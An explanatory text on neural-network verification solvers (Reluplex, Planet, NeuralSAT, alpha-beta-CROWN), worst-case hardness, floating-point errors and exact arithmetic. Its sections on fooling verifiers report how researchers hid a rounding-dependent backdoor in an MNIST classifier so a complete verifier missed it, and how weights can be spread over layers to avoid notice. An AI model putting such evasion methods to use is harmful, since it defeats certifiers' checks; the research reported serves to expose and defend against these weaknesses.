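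For the absolute-value network, the solver can find a solution this way without splitting on either ReLU. The query is for an input x between 0 and 1 with an output y between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0, so the solver raises y to 0.5. Since y = f1 + f2, a pivot lets it raise f1 to 0.5. Now f1 is 0.5 while b1 is 0, which breaks the first ReLU, so the solver sets b1 to 0.5. The equation b1 = x then requires x to be 0.5, and b2 = −x requires b2 to be −0.5. The second ReLU needs no repair because its output is still 0, which is correct for a negative input. The solver returns SAT with x = 0.5.

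Repairs alone might never end, because repairing one ReLU can break another. Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. The number of ReLUs is finite, so the splitting must end. They prove that the algorithm is sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic, which their program did not use.

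### Tightening bounds

Tight bounds can settle a ReLU's state before the search begins, and a solver can tighten them further as it goes. If the table contains an equation v = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, and each xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, then v satisfies:

```
v ≥ (sum of cj·lj over all positive cj) + (sum of cj·uj over all negative cj)
v ≤ (sum of cj·uj over all positive cj) + (sum of cj·lj over all negative cj)
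```

A ReLU needs no split once the new bounds on its input rule out one of its states. If some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the current case is contradictory.

This is enough to solve the toy query from the section on encoding, which has two ReLUs in sequence. Since b1 = x1 − x2, with x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1, b1 lies between 1 and 4 and the first ReLU is active. Then b2 = −2·f1 lies between −8 and −2, so the second ReLU is inactive and the output is 0. The query requires an output of at least 0.25, so it is UNSAT.

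So far the method gives the same results as interval arithmetic. Pivots can tighten the bounds because they produce new equations, which may relate variables that did not appear together in any original equation. In the example from Duong and colleagues, the original equation for b1 gives a lower bound of −0.5, which leaves the first ReLU undecided. A pivot that replaces x2 with b2 turns the equation into b1 = −x1 + 0.5·b2 + 1.5. Once the search has established b2 ≥ 0, the lower bound of b1 rises to −1 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the first ReLU must be active.

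Tightening takes time, and ordinary simplex programs use it sparingly, but Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile for ReLU networks. On ACAS Xu, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for tightening to fix the rest. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and for the properties that the tool could decide, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property. The average was 47 for the property that limits the "clear of conflict" score for distant, slow intruders. That depth would allow 2⁴⁷ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴) combinations, but the solver made only about 37,000 splits per network that it completed.

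### Planet: approximating the undecided ReLUs

While a ReLU is undecided, Reluplex's linear constraints only loosely relate its output to its input. Planet, the tool presented in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), tightens this relation by enclosing each undecided ReLU in the same triangle that results from relaxing the 0/1 variable of the mixed-integer encoding. A SAT solver makes the guesses and learns the clauses. Before each new guess, a linear programming (LP) solver checks whether the constraints, with the triangles in place of the undecided ReLUs, still have a solution. If not, the SAT solver can discard the current case without splitting further.

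This approximation settles Duong and colleagues' example without any guesses. The input b2 lies between −4 and 2, so the upper side of its triangle is f2 ≤ (b2 + 4)/3. Substituting this into the equation for y gives y ≤ (x1 + x2)/3 − f1. The triangle for the first ReLU includes f1 ≥ 0 and f1 ≥ b1. Adding a third of the first inequality to two thirds of the second gives f1 ≥ (2/3)·b1, and therefore y ≤ (2/3)·x1 − 2/3. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 0, and the query for y > 0 is UNSAT. Interval arithmetic would show only that y is at most 1.

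Tighter bounds on a ReLU's input give a tighter triangle approximation. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how Planet starts with interval arithmetic and then improves each node's bounds by calling the LP solver. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes Planet's approximation as tighter than Reluplex's, but notes that Planet has no rule for choosing which ReLU to split first. Both papers treat Planet and Reluplex as forms of branch and bound, a general method that divides a problem into parts, computes a bound for each, discards the parts whose bounds exclude a solution, and divides the others again.

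### Why the worst case remains hard

Improvements of this kind are unlikely to make every query easy. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's length. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be efficiently translated into it. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

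Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in Katz and colleagues' original proof that verification is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as evidence, but did not rule out that even the shortest counterexample might consist of fractions too long to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead used the state of every ReLU, which takes one bit per ReLU. Fixing the states leaves only a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

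Sälzer and Lange also proved, in the extended version *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), that a short counterexample exists whenever the property is false. If a linear program has rational coefficients and an optimal solution, it has an optimal solution whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the program. This is because one can look for the solution at a corner of the polyhedron, where enough constraints hold with equality to determine the point. Cramer's rule expresses each coordinate of the corner as a ratio of two determinants, and the number of digits in a determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix and the length of its entries. This argument depends on rational weights. An UNSAT answer has no comparable guarantee of short evidence.

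To show that verification is as hard as any problem in NP, the proof translates 3SAT into a query. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each an "or" of three true/false variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it consists of small building blocks:

```
not(x)       = 1 − x
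or(x, y, z)  = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
bool(x)      = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2
```

The "or" block outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. With m clauses, the "or" outputs sum to m exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. This only works if every input is 0 or 1, but linear bounds on an input also allow the values in between. The "bool" block therefore computes |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The query requires a sum of m and every "bool" output to be 0, so it is SAT exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. In the original proof, the corresponding block had a tolerance ε and wrongly accepted inputs such as 2ε.

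Sälzer and Lange show that even very simple networks are hard in this sense. The problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time by trying every combination of their states. These results concern the worst case and do not predict how long a particular network will take to verify. As the ACAS Xu figures show, a solver may need only a tiny fraction of the possible splits.

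### Learning better clauses

Duong and colleagues argue that Reluplex and Planet lost much of the benefit of modern SAT solvers because they handled the ReLU cases mainly in the linear part of the solver. This seems a little unfair to Planet, whose SAT solver does learn clauses. Their tool, NeuralSAT, gives every ReLU a Boolean variable and adds restarts. After 300 cases or 50 seconds, for example, it discards all its guesses and starts again in a different order. It keeps the learned clauses, which remain valid because they follow from the query. On one challenging benchmark, clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems solved by 53%.

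A clause that lists every current guess is correct but nearly useless, since it excludes only the case the solver has just finished. To find shorter clauses, *DeepCDCL* (2024) uses the LP solver Gurobi to look for a smaller set of guesses that is still contradictory. This search takes many LP calls, so the tool runs it in a separate thread. DeepCDCL builds on Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou's developers were also working towards clause learning, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a simpler way to save and restore the solver's state as a step in that direction.

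*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) instead obtains the clause from the proof of the contradiction, as Isac and colleagues had suggested in their work on shortening proofs. It combines the SAT solver CaDiCaL with Marabou. When Marabou finds a case contradictory, it also produces the multipliers that combine the linear constraints into the contradiction. PICID checks which bounds this combination uses. Some come directly from the query or from a guess, while Marabou derived others by tightening. PICID examines the derivation of each derived bound in the same way until only original bounds and guesses remain, and forms the clause from those guesses.

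In Duong and colleagues' example, the first contradiction comes from combining y = −f1 + f2 − 1 with the bounds f1 ≥ 0, f2 ≤ 0 and y > 0. Only f2 ≤ 0 comes from a guess, so the clause contains only the second ReLU. It would omit any guess about the first ReLU, even if the solver had made it earlier.

### Bound propagation on graphics processors

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN gains speed by computing bounds through substitution instead of solving a linear program, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top of Planet's triangle, and the lower line is f = α·b, where α may be any number from 0 to 1. Starting at the output, the verifier replaces each ReLU with whichever line gives a valid bound, substitutes the weighted sum from the layer before,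 and continues back to the inputs. The result is a single linear expression in the inputs, whose extreme value over a box is easy to find because each input takes its upper or lower limit according to the sign of its coefficient.

The choice of α affects how tight the bound is. In Duong and colleagues' example, setting α = 0 for the first ReLU gives an upper bound of 1 on y, and α = 1 gives 1/6. Setting α = 2/3 gives 0, the same bound as the calculation with triangles, so the query is UNSAT without a split. No binary floating-point number equals 2/3 exactly, and every nearby value of α gives a bound slightly above 0. A verifier that stores α in floating point would have to split this query or risk reporting UNSAT because of a rounding error.

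One pass through the network takes about as much computation as a gradient in training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts of the problem at once. The procedure that Li and colleagues describe first searches for a counterexample with gradient steps, then tries a single pass of bounds. If neither settles the query, it repeatedly halves the input box. One way to choose which input to halve is to multiply the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and pick the input with the largest product. Smaller boxes have tighter bounds and fewer undecided ReLUs. Unlike splitting on ReLUs, which ends once every ReLU's state is fixed, halving could go on forever, so the solver may reach a time limit and return "unknown". Duong and colleagues list alpha-beta-CROWN among the leading tools that also split on ReLUs.

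These solvers use linear programming in different ways. Reluplex, Marabou and PICID run simplex throughout the search, and Planet calls an LP solver before every guess. NeuralSAT first uses an LP solver to check whether the current case is possible, then uses bound propagation to fix further ReLUs. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses substitution instead of an LP solver, but its bound is still a weighted sum of linear constraints. An LP solver would look for the best possible weights, whereas bound propagation uses the weights that follow from its choice of lines. For the same bounds on the hidden nodes, bound propagation can therefore give a bound as tight as that of the linear program with triangles, but never a tighter one.

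## How rounding errors make a verifier wrong

The toy network that adds 16 and then subtracts it has a counterpart in double precision, y = ReLU(x + 2⁵³) − 2⁵³. For x = 1, exact arithmetic gives y = 1, but double precision gives y = 0, because a 53-bit significand can store only even numbers between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴, and 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. The next larger double-precision input, about 1 + 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, gives y = 2.

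For x between 0 and 1, a verifier that computes bounds node by node in double precision therefore gets an upper bound of 0 for y and wrongly reports UNSAT for the property that y never exceeds 0.5. Another verifier, also using double precision, might notice that the ReLU is always active, remove it, and cancel the two constants before adding x. With only the order of operations changed, it would get y = x and report SAT.

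### How a rounding error reaches the verdict

One way rounding affects a verdict is through the order in which the solver adds terms, and users have little control over that order. Solvers merge layers, reorder terms and simplify equations before the search begins, and commercial solvers do not disclose all of these steps.

Rounding errors in bounds can also make a verifier wrong. An upper bound is valid only if it is at least as large as the true maximum, and rounding to the nearest floating-point number can lower it. In the example, the upper bound of the hidden node falls from 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. Rounding it up instead would give 2⁵³ + 2, and so an upper bound of 2 for y, which is loose but valid. If the true upper bound of a ReLU's input is slightly above 0 but the computed one is 0, the verifier fixes the ReLU as inactive, which removes its output from the network. The lost output is tiny,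 but a large weight in a later layer can magnify it.

Simplex adds another source of error because each pivot divides an equation by one of its coefficients. Suppose the constraints are 10⁻²⁰·x + y = 1 and x + y = 2, whose solution has x and y both very close to 1. If the solver pivots on the tiny coefficient, it gets x = 10²⁰·(1 − y). Substituting this into the other equation gives (1 − 10²⁰)·y = 2 − 10²⁰. In double precision, both 1 − 10²⁰ and 2 − 10²⁰ round to −10²⁰, so y becomes 1 and x becomes 0. If the query also requires x ≥ 0.5, the solver reports UNSAT, although a solution exists. Starting with x = 2 − y would have avoided the error. A tiny coefficient may itself be a rounding error. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes to about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ in double precision instead of 0.

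Linear and mixed-integer solvers also use tolerances, because computed values rarely satisfy constraints exactly. By default, Gurobi accepts a linear constraint that is off by up to 10⁻⁶ and a 0/1 variable within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number. These tolerances mostly produce false counterexamples. In the mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU with an upper bound of 10⁶, the inequality f ≤ 10⁶·d should force the output f to 0 when the 0/1 variable d is 0. If the solver accepts d = 10⁻⁵ as 0, f can be as large as 10. Running the network on the resulting input exposes the mistake.

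A tolerance on optimality can cause a false UNSAT, which is harder to notice than a false SAT. Many verifiers prove robustness by minimising the margin, which is the score of the right label minus the highest other score. Simplex stops when no variable can lower the margin by more than a small amount per unit, typically 10⁻⁶. Suppose the margin is 0.001 − 5 × 10⁻⁷·v, where v lies between 0 and 10,000. The solver may stop at v = 0 and return a minimum of 0.001, although the true minimum is −0.004, at v = 10,000. The verifier then reports that the network is robust.

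### Reluplex's safeguards

Katz and colleagues used double precision for Reluplex and took several precautions against rounding errors. Their solver tries to avoid pivots that divide by extremely small numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, it also measures the accumulated error. It recalculates the basic variables from the original equations, using the current values of the non-basic variables, and adds up the absolute differences between the recalculated and current values. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, the solver rebuilds its table from the original equations. This usually takes far fewer pivots than the solver has made so far, so less error builds up. Most of their experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

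Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards do not guarantee soundness. One reason is that the solver may discard a case before it measures the error. The solver also measures the error only for the current values, and it does so in floating point too. Rebuilding the table corrects the equations but does not by itself correct bounds that the solver derived from a faulty table.

### Contradicting a complete verifier

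Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs that contradict the results of MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses the mixed-integer encoding and the solver Gurobi. They tested two networks, one that classified handwritten digits from MNIST and one that classified small colour photographs from CIFAR10. Each had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and training had made both unusually robust. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.1 in the digits and 2/255 in the photographs.

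They had noticed that changing a single pixel by less than 10⁻⁶ made the network's scores fluctuate irregularly, even when every ReLU kept its state. Rounding caused these fluctuations, which could change the classification if the margin was small enough. To find such cases, they first darkened an image to the point where MIPVerify still called it robust but would not if they darkened it by a further factor of about 10⁻⁷. Next they used the verifier to find a permitted change to this image that brought the margin close to its minimum. Finally they added random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches, ran the network each time, and kept the changes that lowered the margin. If the margin became negative, the network had misclassified an image that MIPVerify had proved it would classify correctly.

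They tried this on 32 images from each of the two datasets, using five programs for computing convolutions, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The table shows the number of successes out of 32.

| Convolution program | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
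| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 successes. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting margin was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. In 18 of these, the margin was already negative before the random changes. The largest margin the search overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. Many of the failures began with much larger margins, partly because the verifier had timed out during the search.

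These results combine rounding in the verifier with rounding in the network, because Jia and Rinard judged each image by running the network in floating point. Some of the 82 images might satisfy the property in exact arithmetic. For those images, MIPVerify's answer would be correct for the exact network and wrong only for the network as run.

The incomplete verifier CROWN, a predecessor of alpha-beta-CROWN, was harder to contradict. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are loose, so it can only prove properties that hold with some margin. Jia and Rinard therefore built a network for which its proof would be wrong in floating point. The network outputs two scores, a ReLU node u and the constant 10⁻⁷. They set the biases so that every earlier ReLU is always active and the maximum input to u is 0. CROWN correctly derives that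 u is always 0 in exact arithmetic, so the constant is always the higher score. In floating point, rounding can push u above 10⁻⁷, and they found inputs that did this with all five programs. To make the scores look less suspicious, a designer could multiply them by 10⁷ and spread this factor over several layers.

### Networks built to mislead a solver

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, produced clearer evidence of errors in the verifier itself. They also used MIPVerify, but their counterexamples have wide margins and hold in exact arithmetic as well as on the running network. Their simplest network has an input x between 0 and 1 and a very large constant ω:

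```
A  = ReLU(x − 0.5)
B  = ReLU(σ·A + 1)            (σ is a number below −2)
C  = ReLU(ω·B − ω + 1)
y1 = C        y2 = ReLU(1 − 2·C)
```

If x is at most 0.5, A is 0 and B is 1, so C is ω − ω + 1 = 1. Then y1 is 1, y2 is 0, and the network chooses the first label. If x is noticeably larger, B falls below 1, the large weight makes C equal to 0, and the network chooses the second label. The running network adds the bias of 1 last, so it computes C correctly. A solver that calculates ω + 1 − ω loses the 1 to rounding and gets C = 0 for every input, so the network appears never to choose the first label.

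Zombori and colleagues asked MIPVerify whether any input between 0 and 1 receives a different label from x = 0.75. The correct answer is yes. They tested 500 values of σ, each with every power of two from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰ as ω. Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK all gave the wrong answer every time. Starting at 2⁵⁴ matters because −2⁵³ + 1 is exactly representable in double precision, so with ω = 2⁵³, a solver that added 1 to −ω first would keep the 1. From 2⁵⁴ on, the 1 is lost whether the solver adds it to ω or to −ω.

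Weights this large are easy to spot, but spreading ω over 20 or 50 layers reduces the typical weight to about 6.5 or 2.1. All three solvers still failed on every such network with ω above 2⁵⁴, and on more than 92% of those with ω equal to 2⁵⁴.

They then used the construction to hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the modified network replaces its answer with the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so a permitted change of 0.1 is enough to trigger the backdoor on any image. An adversarial error therefore exists for 100% of the test images, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the original network.

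Zombori and colleagues propose defending against the backdoor by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. The two copies of ω then no longer cancel, and their difference is typically in the millions, far larger than the 1 that the solver previously lost to rounding. If the difference is negative, C is always 0 and the backdoor stops working. If it is positive, the backdoor still works but no longer depends on rounding, so the verifier can find it. The original classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%.

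Each outcome has a probability of about one half. If the backdoor stops working, the verifier finds nothing wrong, although the original network is still dangerous. An authority would have to repeat the test with new random changes, or approve only the changed network. Even when the backdoor survived, the verifier revealed it for only 98.3% of the test images. With larger random changes, of up to one part in a thousand, this fell to 75.85%. The defence also targets only this attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

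In brief tests without tuning, they ran the networks on several other verifiers. ReluVal, which uses symbolic interval arithmetic, found the counterexample in the simple network. However, it widens its intervals by a fixed constant, regardless of the size of the numbers, so a different network might make it give a wrong answer. nnenum wrongly reported 180 of 980 backdoored images as safe and left the other 800 undecided. RefinePoly wrongly reported 33 of 980 as safe, even though DeepPoly, the method it builds on, is supposed to account for floating-point errors. Neurify reported all 1,000 images as safe, but some of its bounds were infinite or not a number (NaN), so an ordinary bug may be responsible.

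### Wrong verdicts in competitions and benchmarks

Competition records contain many wrong verdicts, but few that anyone has traced to rounding. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026:

| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
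| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 |

These totals combine false UNSAT verdicts with invalid counterexamples. Agate's total comes largely from the late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. On safeNLP, a set of queries about sentence classifiers, the two leading tools found 662 SAT answers and Agate received 661 penalties. SobolBox is unsound by design. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on safeNLP and the other eight on SoundnessBench, but the cause cannot be determined from the published scores. Rounding may have contributed, since inputs must now satisfy their constraints exactly.

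A penalty subtracts 150 points, and a correct answer adds 10. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers on safeNLP but ended with −3,270 points, which counted as a score of 0.

PyRAT is one of the few entrants whose developers promise to account for floating-point errors. In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers made this promise without restriction, and PyRAT competed on a machine without a GPU. In 2026 it ran on a machine with a GPU, but the promise covered only CPU computation. PyRAT received no penalties in 2026, but that does not show whether its UNSAT verdicts were free of rounding errors.

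Planted counterexamples make false UNSAT verdicts easier to identify. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) hid 206 of them in 26 networks and ran alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou on those networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly reported UNSAT on some networks with average pooling, sometimes for every planted counterexample. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported UNSAT on one network with the hyperbolic tangent and on two vision transformers (image classifiers with attention layers).

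The errors with average pooling came from a bug in a library that both tools used, not from rounding. The library computed bounds as if the pooling window always moved by its own width at each step. When the window moved by a different amount, the bounds were invalid, and the library gave no warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's quadratic programming engine. Zhou and colleagues also recall that Marabou had reported every vision transformer query in VNN-COMP 2023 as verified, a result that the organisers later found unsound because of problems with an external solver.

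No tool gave a false UNSAT on the fully connected ReLU networks or the convolutional ReLU networks without average pooling. This is reassuring about ordinary bugs but provides little evidence about rounding. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the planted counterexamples lay on average 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ from the nearest correctly classified input. Rounding errors in double precision are usually much too small to hide a violation that extends this far.

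Verifiers for general software can also give wrong answers about neural networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight of these verifiers on 912 problems. PeSCo wrongly reported 10 properties as true, or 27 when the code for mathematical functions from the C library musl was included. CBMC wrongly reported 121 properties as false without the musl code and 25 with it, which suggests that most of these errors came from missing function definitions rather than rounding.

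### Contrived networks and narrow margins

Rounding causes false verdicts mainly for contrived networks or when the margin is close to zero. If a counterexample violates a property by a wide margin, only a large error can hide it, and the weights of ordinary networks seldom magnify errors of 10⁻¹⁶ that much. To get false verdicts, Jia and Rinard had to search for images at the edge of robustness, and Zombori and colleagues had to design their networks' weights. For a network that its own developers trained and tested, an ordinary bug in the verifier is probably a greater risk than rounding.

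Narrow margins also occur in normal use. A bisection search for the largest safe distance around an input will eventually test distances where the margin is almost zero. Contrived networks matter when someone submitting a network for certification has a reason to deceive the authority. The backdoor of Zombori and colleagues changes the label outright, and an attacker can avoid conspicuous weights by spreading their effect over many layers.

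Jia and Rinard warn that a safety margin, such as verifying robustness for changes of up to 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999, gives no guarantee because the complete verifiers then available did not bound their own floating-point error. They also mention that Reluplex and MIPVerify had occasionally given incorrect results on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify had returned invalid numbers for networks with some weights or nodes removed. No fixed margin is enough for every network. For instance, replacing 2⁵³ with 2⁶⁰ in the example at the start of this section makes the computed output 0 for every x from 0 to 128.

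## Solving with exact rational numbers

A solver that calculates with fractions never rounds and needs no tolerances. It calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 1 regardless of the order in which it adds the terms. However, the numerator and denominator of an exact fraction can each grow to thousands of bits during a search, while a double-precision number always takes 64 bits. Several solvers therefore do most of their calculations in floating point and use exact arithmetic only where an error could change the verdict.

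### How long the fractions become

An exact solver stores a fraction as two integers of unlimited length, usually using a library such as GMP. To add 1/6 and 1/10, it cross-multiplies to get 16/60, then divides both parts by their greatest common divisor, 4, to get 4/15. This takes three multiplications, an addition and a search for the common divisor, whereas floating-point addition takes a single processor instruction. Each step also takes longer as the integers grow. Storing whole constraints with integer coefficients avoids some of this work. Gokavarapu multiplies each inequality by a common denominator and removes any common factor, which turns (3/4)·x + (5/8)·y ≤ 1/2 into 6x + 5y ≤ 4.

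Running a network in exact arithmetic takes little computation. A single-precision weight is an integer of at most 24 bits times a power of two, so sums and products of weights and inputs have only powers of two as denominators. A ReLU either keeps its input or replaces it with 0. Each layer lengthens the numbers by about 24 bits for its weights, plus some for the sums and for differences in the weights' sizes. An ACAS Xu network has seven layers of weights, so its exact outputs typically have a few hundred bits.

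Simplex produces longer fractions because each pivot divides by a coefficient. Solving t = (3/4)·x + (5/8)·y for x gives x = (4/3)·t − (5/6)·y, where the denominators are no longer powers of two. Later pivots multiply these denominators by others. Bound propagation can also require division, since the upper edge of a ReLU's triangle relaxation has slope u/(u − l), which is 1/3 for l = −4 and u = 2.

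The growth has a limit, however many pivots the solver makes. By Cramer's rule, every coefficient in the table is a ratio of two determinants formed from the original coefficients. Hadamard's bound states that a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of its rows, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. If an m×m matrix contains integers of up to b bits, each row is at most √m · 2ᵇ long, and therefore:

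```
|det A|       ≤  (√m · 2^b)^m
log2 |det A|  ≤  m · (b + ½·log2 m)
```

For m = 300 and b = 24, this gives 300 · (24 + 4.1), or roughly 8,400 bits (about 2,500 decimal digits). A table of 300 by 300 such fractions would take about 190 MB, compared with 0.7 MB in double precision. Multiplying two 8,400-bit integers by the schoolbook method takes about 17,000 multiplications of 64-bit words. b = 24 is a low estimate, because whole-number coefficients need up to 34 bits if the largest weight in an equation is 2¹⁰ times the smallest. The limit applies only if the solver keeps cancelling common factors. Without cancellation, the integers could double in length with every pivot.

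Most problems stay far below this limit because their matrices are sparse (most coefficients are 0). In a network, each equation involves only one layer's values. At the start of the search, each equation also has its own basic variable, which has coefficient 1 and appears in no other equation. That variable's column and one row drop out of the determinant. If pivots have replaced only 20 of these variables, the determinant is about 20 by 20, and the bound falls to about 520 bits. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) notes that exact methods can be highly efficient if the problem is small or the intermediate numbers stay short.

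### The 2017 comparison with SMT solvers

Katz and colleagues used floating point in Reluplex partly because they considered exact rational arithmetic to be usually at least ten times slower. They also pointed out that a large network can require millions of pivots, each of which multiplies and divides possibly very long fractions. The table gives the full results of their comparison of four SMT solvers, Gurobi and Reluplex on eight simple satisfiable queries, with a limit of four hours per query. The queries concerned two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks, and each required one output to be at least some constant.

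| Solver | Arithmetic | Solved, of 8 | Time for the solved queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | exact | 0 | – |
| Z3 | exact | 0 | – |
| Yices | exact | 2 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSat | exact | 2 | 2,040 s and 9,780 s |
| Gurobi | floating point | 3 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | floating point | 8 | 2 s to 93 s |

The SMT solvers used exact arithmetic and lacked direct support for ReLUs. Reluplex differed in both respects, so the test cannot show how much each contributed to the SMT solvers' difficulty. Gurobi used floating point and still timed out five times, so floating point alone was not enough. Even with exact arithmetic, Yices solved the first query in one second, while Reluplex needed eight. Every query was satisfiable, so the test does not measure how long an exact UNSAT proof takes.

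These results are now mainly of historical interest, since SMT solvers have changed a lot and cvc5 has replaced CVC4. Researchers continued to use exact solvers on parts of networks. For example, *Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* (2020) uses Z3 to find a small set of inputs that explains a network's decision. The method encodes only a simple set of linear constraints and uses gradients in place of the deeper layers. The paper justifies this by the exponential complexity of the decision procedures and the number of parameters, not by the extra computation that fractions require.

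### Checking a floating-point result exactly

Simplex ends with a basis, which lists the basic variables and the bound at which each non-basic variable lies. This list contains no rounded numbers, so a solver can find the basis in floating point, then get the exact values by solving one system of linear equations from the original constraints in fractions. If all the values are within their bounds, the answer is SAT. If some basic variable is out of bounds and its exact equation shows that no other variable can correct it, the answer is UNSAT.

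In an earlier example, a double-precision solver calculated x = 0 for the constraints 10⁻²⁰·x + y = 1, x + y = 2 and x ≥ 0.5, and reported UNSAT. Its final basis, in which x and y were the basic variables, was still correct. Solving the two equations exactly gives x = 10²⁰/(10²⁰ − 1), which is slightly above 1, so the corrected answer is SAT.

Sometimes the basis itself is wrong, and the exact values then prove neither verdict. A solver can continue from that basis with exact pivots. QSopt_ex, an exact solver for linear programs, instead repeats the floating-point calculation at increasing precision, starting from the basis it already has, until a basis passes the exact check, which is the only step that uses fractions.

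SoPlex, the linear programming solver in the SCIP optimisation package, can use iterative refinement instead. It calculates exactly how far an approximate solution is from satisfying the constraints, magnifies this error, solves for a correction in ordinary floating point, scales the correction back down, and adds it to the solution. For the equation 3x = 1, a machine with three decimal digits gets x = 0.333. The exact error is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. Magnifying it 1,000 times gives the equation 3d = 1, so d = 0.333. Dividing d by 1,000 and adding it to x gives 0.333333. After enough rounds, the solver looks for a fraction with a small denominator close to this value, finds 1/3, and confirms it by substitution. The solver keeps the original constraints, the errors and the accumulated solution exact, and uses floating point only for the repeated solving. If the denominator has k digits, the solver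 needs about 2k correct digits to be certain of finding the right fraction.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proposed replaying floating-point solutions in precise arithmetic for neural networks, but left this to future work. A later, related approach uses cvc5 to re-solve only the cases whose floating-point proofs fail an exact check.

### Safe bounds from approximate multipliers

To discard a case, a verifier only needs a valid lower bound on some quantity, such as the margin between two scores, so it often doesn't need the exact solution of a linear program. Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published a method in 2004 that derives such a bound from an approximate solution.

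Suppose the solver minimises c·x, where x satisfies the constraints A·x ≥ d and each xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. A linear programming solver also returns a list y of multipliers, one per constraint, which show how to combine the constraints into a bound on c·x. For any multipliers that are zero or positive:

```
c·x  =  y·(A·x) + r·x        where r = c − Aᵀ·y
     ≥  y·d + (sum over all j of the smaller of rj·lj and rj·uj)
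```

Rounding errors in the multipliers can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. To keep the bound valid, the solver must calculate the second line with fractions or round every step down. Either method takes far less work than solving a linear program. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time for checking a combination of constraints is proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. This slightly underestimates the time for long fractions, because multiplication time grows faster than the length of the numbers.

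The method would have prevented the false robustness verdict caused by a solver's tolerance. In that example, the margin was 0.001 − 5 × 10⁻⁷·v, with v between 0 and 10,000. With multipliers of 0, the remainder r is the coefficient of v, −5 × 10⁻⁷. The smaller of r·0 and r·10,000 is −0.005. Adding this to 0.001 gives a safe bound of −0.004, which is the true minimum. Because this bound is negative, the verifier would not report that the network is robust.

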